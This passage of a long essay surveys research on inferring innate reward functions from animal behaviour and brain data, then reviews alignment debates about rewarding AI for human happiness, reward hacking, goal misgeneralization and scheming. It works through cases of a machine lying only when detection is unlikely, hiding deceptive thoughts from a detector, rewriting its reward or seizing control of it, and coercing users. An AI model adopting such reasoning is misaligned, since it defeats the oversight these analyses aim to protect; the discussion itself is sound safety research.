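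*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed attempts since then. It used recordings of ten thirsty mice that had moved freely for seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. One end point gave water, at most once every 90 seconds. The study used 238 stretches of 500 steps each, while earlier studies of the same recordings had used short, similar stretches of about 20 steps.

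A mouse may run for water, go home and then wander about, and a single reward function would blend these motives together. Ke and colleagues therefore assumed that a mouse is always in one of several hidden modes, each with its own reward function. In their model, the chance of switching modes depends on where the mouse is, and the reward for reaching a place can depend on where the mouse has just been. Their program estimates the modes, rewards and switching probabilities together, using only the sequence of places the mouse visited.

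Three modes fitted best. In one, the mice behaved as if the water port was highly rewarding. In another, the reward was at the central point where they entered and left, and in the third it was spread over the rest of the labyrinth. The researchers named these modes water, home and explore, though they had not given the program the locations of the water or the entrance. They fitted the model to 80 per cent of the recordings, and it predicted the rest better than a model with a single reward function or with simpler switching.

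The result is impressive and the three motives are believable, but it is less clear that the numbers are rewards. In explore mode, the model assigned a mouse at the water port a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ke and colleagues explain this by the 90-second rule, which makes waiting pointless. But a mouse that cared only about water would also leave, because it had learned that no more was coming. The model's reward function may therefore include what is really the mouse's knowledge of the maze.

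The model also includes no comparison between the motives. While a mouse is in water mode, only the water rewards count, and a separate set of probabilities determines when the mode changes. So the results cannot show how much exploring a mouse would give up for a drink. Lists of innate rewards also leave out this exchange rate.

Ke and colleagues tested their method on a simulated animal whose rewards they knew. The animal moved around a grid of 25 squares, looking for water or for home. Only the full version of the model recovered both sets of rewards accurately, and it still performed well when they scrambled 30 per cent of the training data. The test supports the mathematics but is weaker evidence about real mice, because the simulated animal switched between reward functions in just the way the model assumes.

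### Do the inferred rewards match the brain?

Nobody knows the true rewards of real animals, so researchers need another way to check the inferred ones. Ke and colleagues also studied mice that wandered around an empty arena while another team recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum. The model used nine common kinds of movement (such as sniffing, grooming, rearing and running) instead of places, and inferred how rewarding it was to switch from each one to another.

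This time Ke and colleagues reported five modes. Two of them strongly rewarded pausing and became more common late in the recordings, when the mice had slowed down. The correlations between the inferred rewards and average dopamine were 0.48, 0.40, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.04. Even at the highest correlation, the rewards account for less than a quarter of the variation in dopamine.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve on this with the same recordings. Dopamine varies a lot even when a mouse makes the same movement in the same situation, so they inferred a range of possible rewards for each movement rather than a single number. Their best version matched the dopamine measurements better than methods that inferred a fixed reward, but the correlation was still only around 0.3.

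One of Wu and colleagues' simulations shows how much methods that infer rewards from behaviour depend on assumptions. An artificial animal could go to a corner with a reliable reward or to one where the reward varied. The researchers had trained it to avoid risk, and it chose the reliable corner in nine of ten trials. Their method, which assumed the same caution, correctly inferred that both corners were rewarding and that one was unpredictable. But an animal that liked one corner less could have made the same choices. Wu and colleagues claim only to recover a reward function that fits the behaviour and their assumptions, not a unique true one.

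A weak correlation with dopamine is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how high the correlation would be if the method worked perfectly. If dopamine signals prediction errors, it should not match reward exactly even when the inferred rewards are perfect. But a simulation by the team that made the recordings gives some reason to expect a match here, because a simulated learner that treated the measured dopamine as its reward reproduced the mice's movements.

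The most recent work applies the approach to more natural behaviour. In a preprint from October, *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that mice switched between a few objectives during a cricket hunt. In a second experiment, they tracked how the inferred rewards changed as mice learned to follow cues through a labyrinth. In both experiments, the models predicted actions they had not been fitted to.

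The labyrinth result helps us understand learning, but it also shows why these methods don't isolate the innate reward function. An innate liking for water should not change when a mouse learns its way around. If the inferred rewards change, they presumably include secondary rewards, or learned estimates of value, as well as primary rewards.

Researchers could try to separate innate rewards from learned ones by raising groups of mice with different foods, shelters and companions, then watching them all in the same new enclosure. Inferred rewards that appeared in every group would be better candidates for innate ones. They could still have been learned from experiences the groups shared, since all the mice would have drunk their mothers' milk and slept in a nest. Nobody could run this experiment on people, the species of most interest here.

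### Comparing brains with artificial networks

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* considers another way to find out what a brain learns to do. Researchers train artificial neural networks on different tasks and see which network's internal activity best predicts brain recordings. If a network trained to recognise objects matches the visual cortex better than one trained on something else, the visual cortex may have learned to recognise objects too.

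This has worked well for describing what brain areas respond to, particularly in vision, but much less well for identifying objectives. The survey plots scores on nine sets of visual data and finds that they hardly rose in six years, although artificial networks improved enormously at most other things. It also describes two language networks, one trained to predict the next word and the other to translate between English and German. Both were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people listening to English podcasts. These people spoke only English, so their brains had not been trained to translate German. A network can therefore predict brain activity well without sharing the brain's objective.

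The survey suggests that the networks may be too similar to one another, and that the scores may be too noisy or too crude to tell them apart. Better tests could help with all of these problems. But, as with the side room, different objectives can also lead to much the same result. And these comparisons mostly concern the cortex, which on Byrnes's account is the part that learns, so even a perfect match would not show what the hypothalamus rewards.

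### Counting cell types

If genes specify the reward function, they must build cells that implement it, and biologists can now sort those cells into types. They measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells, group cells with similar gene activity, and locate each group in the brain. In 2023, several teams used these methods to produce the first comprehensive cell atlases of the mouse brain, which contain thousands of these groups.

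Chen and Macosko (2026) explain in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that most of the variety among neurons lies deep in the brain, in places such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain far more cells, but largely repeat the same types with modest variations. The results surprised people who had expected the cortex to be the most complicated part, where one earlier estimate had put as many as 1,000 cell types. A human atlas from 2023 also showed great diversity below the cortex, and a map of the human hypothalamus followed in 2025. Researchers can use such maps to look for human counterparts of cells they have tested in mice.

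In a preprint, Chen and Macosko interpret the pattern using Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning system and a steering system. A learning system can improve by adding more copies of the same parts, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network, but a steering system needs specialised parts for each job. They compare the steering system to business software code that handles tax rules and exceptions, where each case needs its own lines.

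The cell counts are good evidence that genes specify the deeper regions in more detail, but weaker evidence that this detail is a reward function. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, for which circuits in the brainstem have to coordinate dozens of muscles in the head, keep food out of the airway and take account of what is in the mouth and stomach. That could require many kinds of cell, none of which need to make anything rewarding. The same regions also control breathing, sleep and body temperature. Nobody knows what fraction of their cell types helps to compute rewards, so we can't use the number of types to estimate even roughly how many innate rewards there are.

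Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring their interpretation and for help with the writing, so it doesn't count as independent support for his theory. But the teams that made the atlases were not testing his theory, so the atlases are independent of it.

A list of cell types is useful as a starting point for experiments. If a type has a distinctive active gene, researchers can use the gene to switch those cells on or off and see what the animal does. In rodents, they have found cells that produce thirst, itch, nausea or a desperate need for air. But learning what a type does takes far more work than identifying it. Liu and colleagues needed a long series of experiments to understand isolation and reunion neurons, which are only two groups of cells in one small nucleus. Most cell types deep in the brain are also rare, with perhaps a few thousand cells each, so they are easy to miss.

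Evidence from people is much cruder. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made patients feel despair, extreme generosity or, in a 2022 report, shame. The report of shame suggests that deep brain regions can help to produce a complex social emotion, and shame is one of the feelings that Byrnes's theory has to explain. But an electrode affects many cells at once, as well as passing fibres, and a few unusual cases can't show what sets off the same cells in everyday life.

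### Following the connections

A cell's function depends on its connections as well as its type. For example, the isolation neurons' different connections have separate effects. To see how a reward gets its value, researchers would want to trace the wiring back from the dopamine cells. That requires a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons.

Researchers can already do this in fruit flies, whose larval and adult brains have both been mapped completely. The fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, as Marblestone describes in Asterisk. Each kind signals to its own compartments of the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate things such as smells with what follows them. Each kind also responds to a different combination of the fly's internal state and outside events.

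Different events can train different compartments in a fly's brain, so the brain doesn't just broadcast one number for how good things are. Similarly, one noise can affect two of a finch's learning systems differently. But a fly with 20 kinds of dopamine neuron doesn't necessarily have 20 innate rewards. Several kinds might respond to the same reward in different ways, and some might signal novelty or movement, as some dopamine neurons do in mice.

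No comparable map existed for any mammal when *NeuroAI for AI Safety* appeared in late 2024. A mouse's brain is vastly larger than a fly's, and a human brain is about a thousand times larger than a mouse's. In 2026, Chen and Macosko still described the steering subsystem as "largely unmapped". Marblestone's view that the mapping would take very large projects still seems fair, though he has an interest in such projects because he co-wrote the survey that recommends them.

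A mouse connectome would help settle whether dopamine cells get their information about reward mainly from the cortex or from the hypothalamus, by showing how many connections come from each and through which cells. It might also reveal candidates for Byrnes's thought assessors, which should receive connections from much of the cortex and send their output to the steering subsystem. If no cells were connected this way, that would be strong evidence against his theory.

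A map of connections would still leave out hormones such as ghrelin, which reach the brain through the blood. It would also miss some of the effects of neuropeptides, signalling molecules that many deep neurons, including the hunger neurons, release and that can act on cells some distance away. And it would show only one animal at one moment. According to Chen and Macosko, puberty, body fat and social rank can alter the strength of innate drives. The same wiring might therefore produce different rewards at different times.

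The connections in an adult brain also reflect what the animal has learned. Inferences from behaviour face the same difficulty, but it may be less severe for wiring. If the steering subsystem changes little with experience, its wiring should be much the same in animals with very different histories. Researchers could test this by comparing several brains, which would also be a good check on Byrnes's division.

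### Why so few people have tried

Progress has been slow partly because these methods are difficult, and partly because most neuroscientists who study reward have asked how animals learn from rewards rather than what makes something rewarding. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly presses a lever or licks a spout for juice or water, in trials that last seconds. The experimenter chooses a reward that the animal is sure to want. This is sensible, because learning would be hard to measure if the reward were also unknown. But it means the experiment takes as given that the animal finds juice or water rewarding, which a study of the reward function would need to explain.

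Studies of people mostly use money as the reward and have the same limitation. In the Iowa gambling task, for example, people draw cards from decks that differ in their wins and losses. Even a perfect model of how people learn to pick the better decks would not explain why they like being with their friends.

Theorists have also had little reason to look for the innate reward function. Programmers can choose the reward function of a reinforcement learning program, so the interesting mathematical problem is how to maximize that reward. Neuroscientists inherited this emphasis when they adopted the theory.

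Hundreds of researchers study feeding, thirst, sleep and sexual behaviour, and much of what they find is about the innate reward function. But they seldom describe their results as a function or measure how one reward trades off against another. Some rewards are also more neglected than others. Companies pay for research on feeding circuits because obesity drugs act on them, while no industry depends on understanding why people want the approval of someone they admire.

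*NeuroAI for AI Safety* calls inferring the brain's objectives "promising yet challenging". It says that inverse reinforcement learning is limited to small problems and relies on assumptions that are probably false. It suggests combining behaviour with brain recordings from the start, so that a reward function would have to explain both. It also suggests studying animals in natural situations, where they pursue what they care about without training.

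Researchers have acted on the second suggestion more than the first. Ke and colleagues analysed much longer recordings than earlier studies had, and Jha and colleagues went on to study hunting. But Ke's and Wu's teams inferred rewards from behaviour alone and only then compared them with dopamine. A method that inferred rewards from behaviour and dopamine together could rule out many reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well. It could not rule out all of them, as the example of the two hungry animals with identical prediction errors shows. It would therefore work best with recordings that began before the animal had learned what to expect.

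## Rewarding a machine for human happiness or approval

Engineers who want a machine to treat people well could reward it whenever people seem happy and let it learn what makes them so. They might then not need to know what the human brain finds rewarding. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed such a machine in 2001, and two leading researchers in reinforcement learning proposed a more flexible version in 2025. Critics have raised much the same objection to both, which is that a powerful enough machine could produce the signs of happiness without making anyone's life better.

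### Smiling faces

Hibbard proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the finished recogniser into a much more intelligent machine, where it would supply the reward. Hibbard hoped that this machine's "primary, innate emotion" would be unconditional love for all humans. In Byrnes's terms, the recogniser would be a steering subsystem, fixed in advance and much simpler than the part that learns.

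In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, asked whether the plan's recogniser would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling person. If so, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006) objected in a message to several mailing lists, *Re: Two draft papers*, that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people, who aren't fooled by molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, from the same year, he added that Yudkowsky's machine had to be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a face.

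The contradiction disappears if the recogniser is separate from the rest of the machine, as in Hibbard's own plan. The machine might correctly identify an image as a drawing and still get the reward if the recogniser classified it as a smile. Similarly, saccharin tastes sweet even to someone who knows it has no calories.

Hibbard's other point, that the recogniser could be extremely accurate, is harder to answer. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replies with a story that he says may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. But when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise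 the weather.

Yudkowsky also counts the ways a recogniser could go wrong. For example, a black-and-white image two pixels wide and two pixels high has 16 possible forms, which can be sorted into smiles and non-smiles in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways. If someone labels ten of the forms, 2⁶, or 64, of those ways still fit every label. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible forms, so any collection of labelled photographs leaves nearly all of them unlabelled. What the recogniser does with the rest depends on how it generalises. People reject the molecular smiley face because they know what they want from the machine, and the photographs don't contain that information.

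This shows that a recogniser could go wrong, but not that it probably would. Image recognisers now generalise far better than the count might suggest, and a current language model can easily explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person. However, a powerful machine would search for whatever earned the highest score rather than meet images at random, so even rare mistakes in the recogniser could matter a great deal.

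### The error Hibbard accepted

Yudkowsky has another objection, which applies even if the recogniser is perfect. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it could fix their faces in a permanent smile.

Hibbard had already revised his plan in 2004, as he pointed out in his message to the mailing lists. In the revised plan, the recogniser would keep learning because the world would keep changing. One set of processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be reinforced when the people it currently recognised agreed with its judgements. Another set would learn how to behave, rewarded by that happiness. Hibbard compared the recogniser's continued learning to the way people keep updating how they read one another's expressions.

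Yudkowsky replied that the machine might then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" The revision is also circular, because the people who correct the recogniser are those it already recognises as people. An early mistake about who counts as a person could therefore reinforce itself.

By 2008, Hibbard had changed the goal to people's "long-term life satisfaction", which a fixed smile would not meet. But in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he accepted that this would fail too, because the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, which might take less effort than improving their lives. He still rejected the argument about smiley faces, which he now called moot, but by then he and Yudkowsky agreed on the more serious problem of a machine modifying people.

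Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, consider what a machine could do if its goal were human welfare, defined in several ways. If the goal were only to minimise suffering, the machine could painlessly kill everyone. If the goal were pleasure, and its designers defined pleasure by activity in the brain's hedonic hotspots, it could use drugs or surgery to make lying on the ground feel perfect. If the goal were satisfied desires, it could rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground, which would be easier than satisfying billions of people whose desires conflict.

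### Would a better measure of reward help?

Engineers don't need to know the human reward function to try Hibbard's plan. But perhaps the plan fails because smiles are a poor measure of happiness, and a complete account of human reward would provide a better one.

If neuroscientists could calculate how rewarding any person's situation was at any moment, a machine that used this measure would not mistake a polite smile for happiness, and would notice hidden pain. This would be an improvement while the machine was weak. But a powerful machine could raise the measure by stimulating the person's reward circuits directly, and it could use a more exact account of those circuits to decide where to put the electrodes.

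A machine might also exploit the formula in less dramatic ways. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, 4 units of food are worth 64 to someone with a deficit of 10 but only 16 to someone with a deficit of 4. A machine rewarded for how much people's meals were worth to them would therefore earn more by starving them first. Its designers could prevent this by also counting the unpleasantness of becoming hungry, but they would have to think of it in advance.

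The main obstacle to plans of this kind is that the machine could learn to control the human happiness or approval its reward depends on, not that the neuroscience is missing. Knowledge of the human reward function would matter more to engineers who wanted to give a machine similar drives of its own.

### Can reward govern a whole mind?

Hibbard and Yudkowsky both assumed that reward could shape a mind at least as capable as a person's. Richard Loosemore disputes this in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* He accepts that reward works in small circuits and simple tasks, where the signal is clear and comes soon after the action, but doubts that it could control an entire intelligent system.

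Loosemore starts with the behaviourists' account of a rat that presses a lever by chance, gets food and becomes more likely to press again. But a student who solves an equation with L'Hôpital's rule, a method from calculus, didn't discover it by trying random actions in the library. A good job comes years after the decision to go to college, so it couldn't reinforce that decision in any simple way. The behaviourists added more and more mechanisms to their theory to deal with such cases. According to Loosemore, these additions ended up providing nearly all of the explanation, and by the 1960s psychologists had given up on reinforcement as an explanation of thought.

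He also expects the necessary computing power to grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. A PC can learn to fly a model helicopter, but he thinks learning to cook a meal would take all the computing power in "the local galactic cluster".

If Loosemore is right, Hibbard's machine would never be intelligent enough to be dangerous, but its designers also couldn't use reward to make an intelligent machine kind.

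One commenter on the essay replies that modern reinforcement learning is much more than the rat's version. A program can predict the reward an action will bring, even far in the future, and choose the action on that basis. Temporal difference learning also deals with the delay between an action and its reward.

Later results count against Loosemore's forecast too. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a far harder task than hovering a helicopter. But AlphaProof began with proofs that people had written, and language models begin with human text, so Loosemore has a point that reward alone doesn't produce these abilities. Reward could still determine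 what a machine pursues without explaining how the machine thinks.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who helped to invent temporal difference learning, argue that AI trained on human judgement can't go far beyond it. If an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, the assistant can never discover good advice that experts underrate. Silver and Sutton would instead reward it for what happens afterwards, using measurements such as heart rate and sleep, or a user's report that a headache has gone. They call these grounded rewards. Their list of possible signals includes hunger, pleasure, pain, profits, exam results and "likes".

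A single fixed measurement would make the machine hard to direct, so one proposal is to have a neural network combine several measurements according to what the user wants. The user's satisfaction would then be used to adjust the combination.

A fitness assistant's reward might be 0.8 times its user's step score plus 0.2 times her sleep score, each out of 10. The assistant starts waking her at 5 a.m. to go walking. Her step score rises from 5 to 9 and her sleep score falls from 8 to 4, so the reward rises from 5.6 to 8.0. She complains, and the weights change to 0.4 for steps and 0.6 for sleep. The same change in her scores would now lower the reward from 6.8 to 6.0, so the assistant learns to let her sleep.

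Silver and Sutton think this kind of correction could stop a paperclip-making machine before it used up the Earth's resources, because people's concern would change its reward. They admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that learning from experience increases some risks. In a podcast, Silver described a system that understands people's "distress signals and their happiness signals", which is close to Hibbard's 2001 proposal.

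### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Byrnes replies in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this plan would produce a machine that doesn't care whether its users live or die. He expects the plan to fail in two ways, both familiar to AI researchers.

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on a reward function in a way its designer did not want. Anthropic's *Reward tampering* describes it as satisfying the letter of the training but not necessarily its spirit. In the racing game Coast Runners, a program learned to collect points by driving its boat in circles instead of finishing the course. Byrnes suggests that a fitness assistant could attach its user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise under threat of death. An assistant with the goal of teaching someone Spanish could bribe the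 examiner.

Goal misgeneralization means learning a goal that matches the reward in training but not in new situations. It can happen because a machine that plans ahead has to judge its plans by learned estimates of value, before any reward arrives. If a plan turns out badly, the reward can correct the estimate for next time. But the correction would come too late if the plan was to copy the machine onto other computers or to rewrite its reward function.

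Byrnes's clearest example is a person whose learned values lead her to refuse an addictive drug, even though it would be very rewarding. Because she never takes it, its reward never changes those values. Someone already addicted to opioids may take naltrexone to block their effect, and so in a sense edit their own reward function. This is sensible for that person, but an engineer would worry about a machine that did the same.

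Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an AI agent taking a test of its hacking skills breaks into an outside company's computers to find out how the test is scored. This looks like reward hacking, because the agent pursued a high score in a way nobody wanted. But the test score may not be a reward used in training. The agent may have learned during training to seek high scores from whatever grades it and carried that goal into the test, which would be goal misgeneralization.

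Silver and Sutton could answer that user feedback would correct such behaviour. Byrnes imagines a system that can adjust the weights on a hundred measurements. If every combination leads to dangerous behaviour when a powerful machine pursues it, being able to adjust the weights doesn't help. And if feedback is the ultimate reward, the machine could force people to give good feedback, or modify them so that they did. This is essentially the error Hibbard acknowledged in 2012.

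Byrnes agrees that engineers can fix most of these problems today by watching what a machine does, changing the reward and training it again. He expects this to keep working until a machine is powerful enough to foresee the correction and plan around it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. Silver and Sutton's plan could therefore work if people found a good enough reward before then, but the two don't explain how anyone would know that a reward was good enough.

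Engineers could also limit a machine to short-term goals, such as improving someone's fitness over the next hour. It would gain little from seizing control. Other researchers at DeepMind have studied one such approach, MONA. Byrnes thinks it may reduce the danger, but would mean giving up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

### Punishing lies

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that a machine given a negative reward for lying and stealing cannot distinguish it from a negative reward for getting caught. If the reward depends only on what people can observe, a lie that nobody notices goes unpunished.

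Suppose a successful lie earns 3, a lie that someone detects costs 10, and p is the chance of detection. The average reward for lying is:

3(1 − p) − 10p

If people detect half of all lies, lying is worth −3.5 on average, and a machine that can't tell one situation from another should learn to be honest. But a machine that can tell when people are checking closely could learn to lie only when they aren't. Lying is worth −8.7 where people detect 90 per cent of lies, and +1.7 where they detect 10 per cent. The machine gains by lying whenever the chance of detection is below 3/13, or about 23 per cent. If the penalty rises to 100, the threshold falls to about 3 per cent, but a lie that nobody could detect is still worth 3.

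Engineers might set traps in which the machine seems able to misbehave safely, and punish it if it does. Byrnes compares such a machine to a prisoner who has been caught several times trying to escape. The punishments teach him which escapes fail, but he will probably still leave if the guards disappear and someone opens the gate. Marius Hobbhahn describes a similar problem in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI. After such training, a model may tell the truth because it is honest or only because it knows someone is testing it, and its behaviour can look the same either way.

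Byrnes argues that a machine may learn "don't lie unless nobody will notice", even though "don't lie" is simpler, because programs easily learn exceptions that affect the reward. For example, a program can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. But an exception has to affect the reward often enough for the program to learn it. If people detected nearly every lie during training, the machine might seldom discover that a lie can increase its reward.

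Byrnes says that nearly all reward functions in current use are doomed to fail in this way. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his essay thinks his argument shows only that they might fail. The commenter seems to be right, since Byrnes acknowledges that reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy that would earn the most reward. Another reader, on the Alignment Forum, asks whether a reward based on the machine's thoughts would have the same weakness. If the reward function measured those thoughts imperfectly, the machine could learn to fake the ones that earn reward.

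### Human text, ratings and written principles

Language models are the best evidence that AI can behave reasonably well without a solution to any of this. A model first learns to predict text written by people. Its developers then ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict these preferences, and use its predictions to reward the first. As with the mouse at the junction, the more consistently people prefer one answer, the larger the difference between the two answers' rewards.

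Developers can also write principles in ordinary language and have a model judge whether an answer follows them. They can ask for honesty or kindness without defining either in code or finding out how the brain rewards it.

The human text probably matters more than the ratings. In Byrnes's account, a model that learns to predict the next word a person would write also learns to write that word itself, so it takes on many of the writers' habits. The writers' human reward functions helped to make them polite, sympathetic and ashamed of cruelty, and the model can pick up some of this without having the drives that produced it. Byrnes therefore accepts, with several caveats, that a language model's apparent kindness is some evidence that it is safe.

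Ratings alone would be open to reward hacking. Byrnes describes what happens when a model pursues the predicted ratings without restraint: it may just print "bean bean bean". Developers usually prevent this by subtracting a penalty for drifting too far from the original model:

reward = predicted rating − β × drift

Suppose β, the weight of the penalty, is 0.5. A sensible answer with a predicted rating of 3 and a drift of 1 scores 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. An answer that just repeats the word "bean" might wrongly get a predicted rating of 9, but a drift of 20 lowers its score to −1. Penalizing drift from human text protects the model from errors in the ratings. Byrnes thinks an equally strong restraint on a future brain-like AI would stop it from doing anything impressive.

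This protection looks weaker in 2026 than it did when most training consisted of predicting text. Developers increasingly reward models for results that a computer can check, such as correct mathematical answers or code that passes its tests. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that models trained this way had often lied and cheated, and he expected more such training to dilute the influence of human text. A commenter on his February 2026 essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that an optimist could accept the growing role of reinforcement learning and still expect models to have human-like goals, because they start by imitating people.

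There are some signs of the problem Byrnes predicts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says that motivations resembling a desire for reward are starting to appear in AI systems. Human text may contribute to this. *Demand characteristics* points out that language models know about ratings and safety tests before anyone trains them with rewards. If a model reasons about what the examiner wants and gets a high reward, training can strengthen that habit.

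Training on text, ratings and principles has worked well enough for companies to sell assistants to the public. It may be less reliable for agents that pursue a score with little supervision, because people would notice fewer of their lies and shortcuts.

So far, ignorance of the human reward function has not stopped anyone from building more capable AI, and Byrnes doesn't expect it to. One reader of his reply to Silver and Sutton suggested that reward hacking might hold progress back, since machines that faked their research results would be of little use. Byrnes answered that people could wait until they were sure of a result, such as money in the bank, before pressing a button to reward the machine. This would produce useful and profitable machines until one could seize the button.

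The gap could matter more if AI stops depending on human text. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that reward hacking will return as a serious problem in the next kind of AI, because engineers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. They could put a language model inside the reward function to judge behaviour by written principles, but he thinks that would only change the form of the hacking. In his 2026 essay, he still expects a superintelligence to be a "ruthless sociopath" unless someone invents a new technique. His forecast depends on a kind of AI that nobody has built. If future systems continue to start from human text, they may never need a human reward function.

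## Copying human social drives into a machine

If general AI comes to depend on reinforcement learning more than on human text, its designers will have to decide what to reward. Hibbard proposed rewarding a machine for making people smile, which would require only a good smile detector. Byrnes would rather give the machine something like the drives that make one person glad when another smiles. Engineers would have to know how those drives work, so his plan depends directly on neuroscience that is still missing.

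### Which drives to copy, and how strongly

Byrnes works on brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns by the same kind of algorithm as the brain. He imagines that someone has worked out that algorithm and asks him what reward function to give it. He published his latest answer, a long set of notes, in July 2026. He starts from the fact that some people are compassionate and honest, so at least one reward function can lead to those traits. Researchers would find the brain circuits that produce these traits, remove the parts that nobody wants in a machine, and write the rest as code.

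Most other proposals for safe AI specify what the machine should pursue, such as carrying out its user's instructions. Under Byrnes's plan, the designers would trust the machine because they understood the drives that produced its goals, even if they could not list those goals.

He would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because a machine that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the machine proud of respecting people's wishes. But if sympathy is too weak, the machine won't help anyone, so the designers have to balance the two.

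Some invented numbers show why this could be difficult. Suppose that ordinary help brings the machine 10 units of sympathy reward and costs 1 in effort. Drugging everyone brings 100 units but costs 30 in lost pride. If w is the weight on sympathy, the two plans score:

ordinary help = 10w − 1

drugging everyone = 100w − 30

Helping beats doing nothing if w is above 0.1, and drugging people beats helping if w is above about 0.32. Any weight between these makes the machine help people. But suppose the machine becomes more powerful and can produce ten times as much bliss, with the same loss of pride. The score for drugging people is now 1,000w − 30, and any weight large enough to make the machine help people would also make it prefer to drug them. No person has ever faced that choice, so the designers can't learn from human experience how the two drives would balance. Byrnes calls the right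 setting an open question.

Spite looks easier to remove. In Byrnes's theory, it is sympathy reversed towards an enemy. If s is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, then roughly:

reward = s × how the other person feels

Suffering that rates −5 is worth −5 to the sufferer's friend (s = +1) and +5 to an enemy (s = −1). A programmer could fix s at +1 so that the machine would never enjoy anyone's pain. But Byrnes thinks a machine incapable of spite might misread spiteful people, because sympathy seems to work partly by briefly feeling what the other person feels. The machine might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

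The machine would also have to recognise people, and existing software for detecting faces and speech could help with that. The harder task is to find the machine's learned concepts of human emotions and label them, so that the reward function can respond to them. Byrnes says this would be easier with a detailed model of human emotions and moods, which nobody has. He thinks a complete human connectome might make one possible, though interpreting it would take an enormous amount of work.

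### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on what the machine does and on the effects people can observe. Nearly all reward functions in use are behaviourist. A reward for curiosity is an exception, because whether something is new depends on what the learner already expects.

In the earlier example, a successful lie earned 3 and a lie that someone detected cost 10, so a lie that nobody could detect always paid. Suppose the reward function also subtracts 4 whenever the machine believes it is deceiving someone. If p is the chance of detection, the average reward for lying becomes:

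3(1 − p) − 10p − 4

Lying now loses 1 even when p is 0. Byrnes thinks human compassion works similarly. He imagines pressing a button that hurts aliens so far away that no news of them could ever reach him. He would feel bad at once, because he would believe they were suffering. A machine with a behaviourist reward function would get no punishment, and if it gained anything by pressing the button, it would learn to press it. Byrnes therefore thinks only a reward that responds to thoughts could make a very capable machine care about harm that people can't observe.

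The machine might learn to hide its thoughts. If the detector flags a deceptive thought only 70 per cent of the time, the average penalty falls to 2.8, so an otherwise undetectable lie that earns 3 before the penalty still earns 0.2 on average. If the detector always misses the thought, the lie earns all 3. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly rewards bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "The Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025, because developers who use it would rapidly lose their best way to find out what a model is doing.

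Byrnes agrees with both of them about language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that a brain-like machine could avoid the most direct form of the problem, because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong. Reward changes only how good or bad each belief feels. If the machine's belief "this is a lie" has a weight of −4, punishment can push the weight to −6, but it doesn't directly reshape the belief so that the detector misses it. A language model lacks this separation, so the same training can change both.

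A week later, Byrnes added a correction. If the machine stumbled on a deception that the detector missed, the reward would still make the machine repeat it. People also avoid feeling sympathy, for instance by not thinking about someone's suffering. One reader suggested that the human system is reliable because knowing what others feel is so useful. Byrnes replied that someone can keep an accurate idea of another person's feelings after it has stopped affecting what he wants, as a good con man presumably does all the time.

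Another reader doubts that the brain has any such system for something as complicated as caring about other people's states of mind, and no experiment has yet found one. Byrnes claims only that the approach is not obviously doomed.

### Mammals and mothers

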